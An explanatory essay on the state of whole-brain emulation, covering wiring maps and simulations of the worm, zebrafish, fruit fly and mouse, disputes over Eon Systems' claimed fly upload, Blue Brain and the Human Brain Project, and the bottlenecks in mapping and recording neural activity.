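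Kassan's comparison with artificial networks is also out of date. He says a network with three layers of 64 units has up to 17 million connections, though his own description gives only about 12,000, and concludes that the cortex is at least 600 billion times more complicated. Today's trillion-parameter models have one parameter for every 100 to 1,000 synapses in the brain. If describing a synapse takes ten thousand numbers, describing the brain's synapses would still take about one million to ten million times as many numbers as these models have parameters. So Kassan's case now depends on how much of that detail matters, which he assumes without showing.

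His doubts about measurement and testing hold up better. He points out that nobody can check a copy of the brain against a specification, because none exists, and that an eye alone can receive far too many different images to test them all. Nobody could therefore prove that a copy is perfect, but tests could still provide good evidence, since people also judge each other's competence from a small sample of behaviour.

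Kassan also uses the history of flight to argue against AI. Fifty years after the Wright brothers first flew in 1903, aircraft had been used in two world wars and had broken the sound barrier, while fifty years of AI had produced only "promises and failures". But he counts the years of flight from the first success and the years of AI from the first attempt, and people had been trying to fly for centuries before 1903.

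Those who reply to sceptics like Kassan usually draw a different lesson from flight. Aeroplanes fly without feathers or flapping wings, so their inventors did not have to build a bird. In the same way, human-level AI may not need synapses, glia or spikes. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks human-level AI is out of reach because the brain is hard to emulate, but it is less reassuring about matching the whole range of human abilities. Aeroplanes fly faster and farther than birds, but they cannot perch on a twig or refuel by catching insects. Those limits do not matter for aeroplanes, because passengers only want to get somewhere.

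## Attempts to rebuild nervous systems

Several groups have tried to copy a real nervous system in a computer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work for worms, zebrafish, fruit flies, mice and people. Two of its five authors helped build models it discusses (Philip Shiu for the fly and Anton Arkhipov for the mouse), so they know the field well but have a stake in it.

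The five authors adopt Sandberg and Bostrom's distinction between simulation and emulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't. They call a model "whole-brain" only if it includes at least 90 per cent of the animal's neurons.

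### The worm

The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the traditional count, though Zanichelli and colleagues use a count of 300. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986, after 15 years of tracing neurons with coloured pens on printed microscope images. They found about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 junctions between neurons and muscles, and 600 gap junctions, through which current passes directly from cell to cell. Their map combined images of five worms, but researchers have since mapped about ten worms individually.

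OpenWorm, an open-source project that began in 2011, set out to simulate a whole worm, from the ion channels in its neurons to its moving body. The wiring map supplied the connections between neurons, but scientists had measured only a few of the worm's ion channels, so the programmers borrowed many values from similar channels in other species. The simulated neurons can make the body crawl. In the version the project described in 2018, however, the body sent no signals back to the neurons, so the worm could not sense where it was going.

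BAAIWorm, a Chinese model from 2024, adds this feedback. It simulates only 136 of the worm's neurons (45 per cent), but in fine detail, with 14 types of ion channel. It also simulates a soft body with 96 muscles. Its builders checked five of the neurons against electrical recordings and gave the others similar settings according to their function. They then used an optimisation procedure to adjust the synapses until the simulated neurons' activity rose and fell together in roughly the same patterns as in real worms. The simulated worm zigzags towards food as real worms do, but has no other behaviour. Because the procedure fitted the synapses to the activity, the match shows that this wiring can produce such activity, but doesn't show that the model's synapses resemble the worm's.

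Better wiring maps alone would not solve the problem. Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head and measured how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring map. One reason is that neurons also release neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can reach cells the releasing neuron has no synapse with. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, and according to Zanichelli and colleagues no simulation includes any. Two worms of the same age and sex can also differ in 40 to 50 per cent of their synaptic connections.

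Recordings of neural activity are still short and incomplete. One of the best sets from freely moving worms covers about 150 neurons in the head, measured 1.7 times a second in 16-minute sessions. Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what each neuron would do next, without using the worm's wiring. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. The researchers estimated from how quickly the error fell with more data that predicting about two minutes would require recordings from some 8,400 worms. Even then, the model would imitate the worm's activity but might not work the way the worm does.

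In 2023 Gal Haspel and colleagues proposed systematically stimulating every neuron and measuring how it turns inputs into outputs. The project would take thousands of hours of experiments, and they have not published a budget.

### The zebrafish larva

A larval zebrafish has about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so a microscope can record most of its brain at once. ZAPBench, a set of recordings published in 2025, covers more than 70,000 neurons in one fish for two hours. Researchers held the fish's head still while it tried to swim in response to moving patterns. They measured each neuron about once a second, roughly a hundred times too slowly to follow the fastest neurons. They are also mapping the same fish's wiring, which would give them both the structure and the activity of one vertebrate brain.

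In a smaller study, Ashwin Vishwanathan and colleagues mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in a part of a fish's brainstem that helps hold the eyes steady. A very simple model using the synapse counts correctly predicted how strongly each group of neurons responded to eye position in recordings from 20 other fish. This suggests that one animal's wiring can help predict neural activity in others, at least in a circuit whose job is simple and already known.

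### The fly

In 2024, the FlyWire project published a map of the whole brain of an adult female fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing, and people spent 33 person-years correcting it, or about half an hour per neuron at 2,000 working hours a year. In 2018, an earlier team needed about 11 hours for each of 120 neurons.

Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a working model in the same year. Their neurons are of the leaky integrate-and-fire type, which add up incoming signals, gradually lose the total, and send a spike if it reaches a threshold. All the neurons have identical settings. The effect of one spike from neuron *j* on neuron *i* is

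*s<sub>j</sub>* × *n<sub>ij</sub>* × *W*,

where *n<sub>ij</sub>* is the number of synapses from *j* to *i*, and *s<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if *j* excites other neurons and −1 if it inhibits them. Another program had predicted from the microscope images which chemical each neuron releases, and this determined the sign. The constant *W* is the same everywhere and is the only number that Shiu and colleagues fitted. They chose it so that activating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, or feeding tube, fire at about 80 per cent of its maximum rate.

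If a neuron receives spikes through 30 excitatory and 10 inhibitory synapses at once, its total rises by 20*W*. The model leaves out several features of a real fly, in which synapses can differ in strength, a neuron can have an unusually low threshold, and hunger can change how synapses and neurons respond. It also has no gap junctions and no learning, and its neurons are silent until something stimulates them.

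Despite these simplifications, 91 per cent of 164 predictions agreed with experiments on real flies. Shiu and colleagues tested which neurons respond to a taste, which ones the fly needs in order to feed, and which ones trigger a behaviour when activated. The model had only one fitted number, *W*, which made it hard to tune to the right answers, so this is strong evidence that the wiring contains much of what determines these behaviours. But the tests concentrated on feeding and on cleaning the antennae, two circuits biologists already knew well, and the researchers had used the feeding circuit to set *W*, so the 91 per cent is not an estimate of the model's accuracy for the whole brain.

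The model has more than 127,400 neurons, enough to pass the 90 per cent threshold for a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues note, however, that nobody had yet simulated a fly brain with normal background activity in all its neurons.

Janne Lappalainen and colleagues used gradient descent to estimate some of what the map leaves out, such as the strength of each type of synapse. Their model of the fly's visual system has about 45,000 neurons of 64 types, connected according to partial wiring maps. After they trained it to detect movement in film clips, the simulated neurons showed known properties of the real ones, such as responding to movement in one direction. The results depended heavily on having the correct wiring and knowing whether each connection excites or inhibits.

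### The "uploaded" fly

In early March 2026 Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the company Eon Systems, posted a video of a virtual fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that he described it as the first whole-brain emulation in a body to produce several behaviours. According to Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes research on brain emulation, Eon's chief executive then seemed to confirm that the company had uploaded a fruit fly.

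The company's own technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), is far more modest. It describes a combination of existing parts, mainly Shiu and colleagues' brain model and NeuroMechFly, a simulated fly body with 87 joints. Shiu works for Eon and took part in the project. The program repeats four steps every 15 milliseconds:

1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. For example, sugar on the legs activates taste neurons.
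2. The brain model calculates how the activity spreads.
3. The program reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands out of the brain and converts it into instructions such as "turn" or "walk faster".
4. The body moves, which changes what the fly senses.

A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body, but Eon used only a handful. The brain model controls the legs indirectly, through separate programs that were trained to imitate real flies and produce the steps. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly a given neuron's activity should affect the turning speed. The simulated fly also has a model of the visual system, but Eon calls its signals "decorative" because they have little influence on behaviour.

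The junk-mail test from the first section applies here. If a few rules, such as "when there is dust on the antennae, groom them", replaced the brain model, the video would probably look much the same. A better test would be to scramble the wiring and see whether the fly still found its food. Eon describes no such comparison, so its demonstration adds little to the evidence Shiu and colleagues had already published.

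Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* quotes Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, as saying he had advised against announcing an upload without very good evidence. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* reports that the technical details made neuroscientists more critical, and that some accused Eon of gross misrepresentation. Eon itself wrote that its results do not prove that structure alone is enough to recover all of a fly's behaviour.

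More virtual flies followed when the Janelia research campus in Virginia released its map of a male fly's central nervous system. People posted videos of the fly brain playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) reports that most of them had no real loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly could play only the one piece of music it had learned, and it made little use of what it saw. In some other projects, people had trained a flexible program on top of the connectome or used backpropagation to adjust the connectome itself. A flexible enough program might also learn the game from the activity of a random network, so we can learn little about the fly from the program's success.

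Mineault nevertheless thinks the new map could make a big difference. It includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, which carries commands from the brain to the muscles. Eon had to replace this part with hand-chosen rules and trained controllers. He thinks getting the complete loop to work in an unaltered connectome is still a research problem.

### A cubic millimetre of mouse

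A mouse has about 70 million neurons, 500 times as many as a fly. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium, funded by the US government, published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. This is about 0.2 per cent of the brain, and the largest piece of a mouse brain that anyone has densely mapped. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the living mouse while it watched films, in 14 sessions of 80 minutes. The volume contains about 120,000 neurons, and software detected 523 million synapses in it. By January 2025, people had checked the outgoing fibres of just over 1,700 neurons, or 1.4 per cent of those in the volume.

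Proofreading is also the largest cost in estimates for a whole mouse brain. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which put imaging at $200–300 million and human proofreading at $7–21 billion, or $100–300 per neuron. Imaging the brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Zanichelli and colleagues, who base their estimate on the microscopes in a current American project, think it would take 40 to 50 to finish in that time.

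Proofreading may become much cheaper. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, recent software makes at least ten times fewer errors of some important kinds, which reduces the cost of proofreading a few cubic millimetres to about the cost of imaging them. If this held for a whole brain, the bill would be $400–600 million. Nobody has shown this at that scale, and current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres. The images of a whole brain would also take up about an exabyte (a million terabytes).

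Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years of its claimed fly emulation, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Both estimates allow about five years for imaging alone, so the company would need a much faster way to map the brain or would have to guess most of the wiring.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Henry Markram's Blue Brain Project, which began in Lausanne in 2005, had to guess the wiring. In 2009 Markram said a human brain could be built within ten years. The project's largest recent model, from 2024, covers part of a young rat's cortex, with 4.2 million neurons of 60 shapes and 14.2 billion synapses.

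The researchers placed the cells according to measured densities, grew their branches by computer from a library of real neurons, and allowed synapses where branches came close together. They then removed synapses until their numbers matched those in real tissue. After they tuned the ion channels and synapses, the model showed realistic background activity and responded to simulated whisker movements at about the right times. It could also reproduce the results of some experiments in which scientists switch off particular neurons.

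The neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that the wiring of such a model is realistic only statistically. It is like a city map that has the right number of streets and junctions but doesn't show where any real street goes. The model may also produce the right activity for the wrong reasons. Suppose a neuron's firing rate is its excitation minus its inhibition. A model neuron with 30 units of excitation and 20 of inhibition fires at a rate of 10, and so does one with 15 and 5. If a drug halves the inhibition, the first fires at 20 and the second at 12.5, so matching the original activity would not show which one is like the real cell.

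Arkhipov and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle built a model of mouse visual cortex and adjusted about 52,000 detailed neurons until the firing rates matched recordings. Some of the model's predictions about wiring were later confirmed. But another study found that the model's pattern of electrical currents was wrong, and to correct it the researchers had to change the connection strengths and add feedback from other brain areas.

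The European Union made Markram's larger plan, the Human Brain Project, one of its flagship research programmes in 2013. It was meant to cost about €1 billion over ten years, and its best-known aim was to simulate a human brain. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its management and narrow focus, and Markram soon lost control of it. The project ended in 2023, having cost about €600 million. It produced detailed brain atlases, software and shared computing services, but no simulated human brain. This failure is good evidence that Markram's timetable was wrong, but weaker evidence against emulation itself, because the project changed direction early and never had a connectome of any mammal to work from.

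### As many neurons as a person

Other researchers have simulated networks as large as the human brain. In 2021 Tadashi Yamazaki and colleagues published a model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons. Japan's K computer took almost ten minutes to simulate one second of its activity. The model could reproduce a reflex that keeps the eyes on a moving scene. In 2024 Wenlian Lu and colleagues in Shanghai reported a simulation of 86 billion neurons, the number in a whole human brain. Its activity resembled the slow changes in blood oxygen that a brain scanner measures.

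In 2025 a Japanese and American team simulated the whole cortex of a mouse on Fugaku, K's successor. The model had about 9 million neurons, each with several compartments, and took about half a minute to simulate one second of activity. Researchers at Jülich in Germany have planned a network the size of the human cortex, with about 20 billion simple neurons, for the supercomputer JUPITER.

Neuromorphic machines use chips that work somewhat like neurons. They keep memory next to the processors and mostly calculate only when a spike arrives, which saves energy and reduces the traffic between memory and processor. SpiNNaker in Manchester, which the Human Brain Project supported, has a million small processors. Intel's Hala Point, from 2024, has room for 1.15 billion neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts. These machines could reduce the energy needed to run an emulation, but building one would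 still require a map of the brain's wiring.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Synapses per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue Brain's rat cortex | 4.2 million | 14.2 billion | 3,400 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 2,900 |
| Hala Point (capacity) | 1.15 billion | 128 billion | 110 |
| Cerebellum on the K computer | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | 80 |
| Lu and colleagues' brain | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 560 |
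| Real human brain | 86 billion | 100–1,000 trillion | 1,200–12,000 |

A network with the right number of synapses emulates a brain only if they connect the right neurons. Lu and colleagues' simulation had 47.8 trillion synapses, and listing where each one leads, at 37 bits per synapse, would take about 220 terabytes. They based the connections on brain scans, which take up a few gigabytes and show only the thick bundles of fibres between regions. Nearly all the wiring therefore came from general rules and random numbers rather than from anyone's brain. Shuffling the connections within each region would leave the simulation just as faithful to the scans, though the same change in a person would presumably destroy their memories and skills.

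The largest piece of human brain mapped in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, roughly a millionth of the whole. When Google and Harvard researchers first released the map, people had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore describe the human-scale simulations as feasibility studies. The simulations show that computers can handle as many simple neurons as a human brain has.

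### Bottlenecks

The table shows how much of each nervous system researchers have mapped and how much of it they can record while the animal is alive.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | All | About 150 |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, checking unfinished | About 80,000 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | All | Tens of thousands |
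| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2 per cent | About 1 million |
| Human | 86 billion | About a millionth | About 100 with one probe |

Mapping can in principle scale to brains of any size, because dead tissue keeps still and researchers can take years over it. Recording neural activity is harder to scale up. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes can distinguish single cells only to a depth of 1 to 1.5 millimetres in a mouse. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the amount of activity data scientists can record per second has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. The best mouse recordings cover a million neurons twice a second. Recording all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would mean collecting data 7,000 times as fast, which would take another 33 years to achieve at the same rate of growth. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that any foreseeable technology will make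 this possible.

They conclude that emulating a mouse will require working out how its neurons behave from their structure and chemistry. Electron microscopes show little of the chemistry. Expansion microscopy, which makes tissue swell so that an ordinary light microscope reveals finer details, can also label particular proteins, but nobody has yet used it to map all the synapses in a mammal's brain.

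Computing power is a smaller problem. Simulating a mouse brain with simple model neurons would require about 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s, which one AI chip can provide, and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, which would take four to eight of the largest chips. The links between the chips might slow the simulation down. Memory and the links between chips are much more serious obstacles to simulating a human brain.

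### Optimists and sceptics

Schons writes on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report that there was no computational model of a worm when Blue Brain started, whereas today there are reconstructed insect brains and several prototype models. He exaggerates the contrast, because his own report mentions a 1991 model of how the worm moves. Mapping has still made real progress, with the cost per neuron falling from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent zebrafish. Fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, by the report's estimate, so more money and staff might speed it up considerably.

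Sceptics can reply that the worm's wiring has been available for 40 years, and nobody has yet produced an accepted emulation of its 300 neurons. Optimists can partly explain this, because the 1986 map contained no information about activity, and scientists could not switch a worm's neurons on with light until 2005. The worm may also be unusually difficult to emulate for its size, since many of its neurons use graded signals instead of spikes and it relies heavily on neuropeptides. This would explain why a simple model works better for some circuits in the fly, even though the fly has almost 500 times as many neurons.

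The fly's success may not carry over to mammals. Mineault notes that flies' brains are very similar to one another and that their wiring largely determines what their circuits do, while in the mammalian cortex much more depends on learning. Learning changes the strength of synapses as well as their number, so counting them may not be enough. Researchers could test this with the MICrONS data, which include both the wiring and the recorded activity of the same mouse. If a model built from the wiring could predict the activity of neurons it had not been fitted to, the optimists would have their first good evidence from a mammal.
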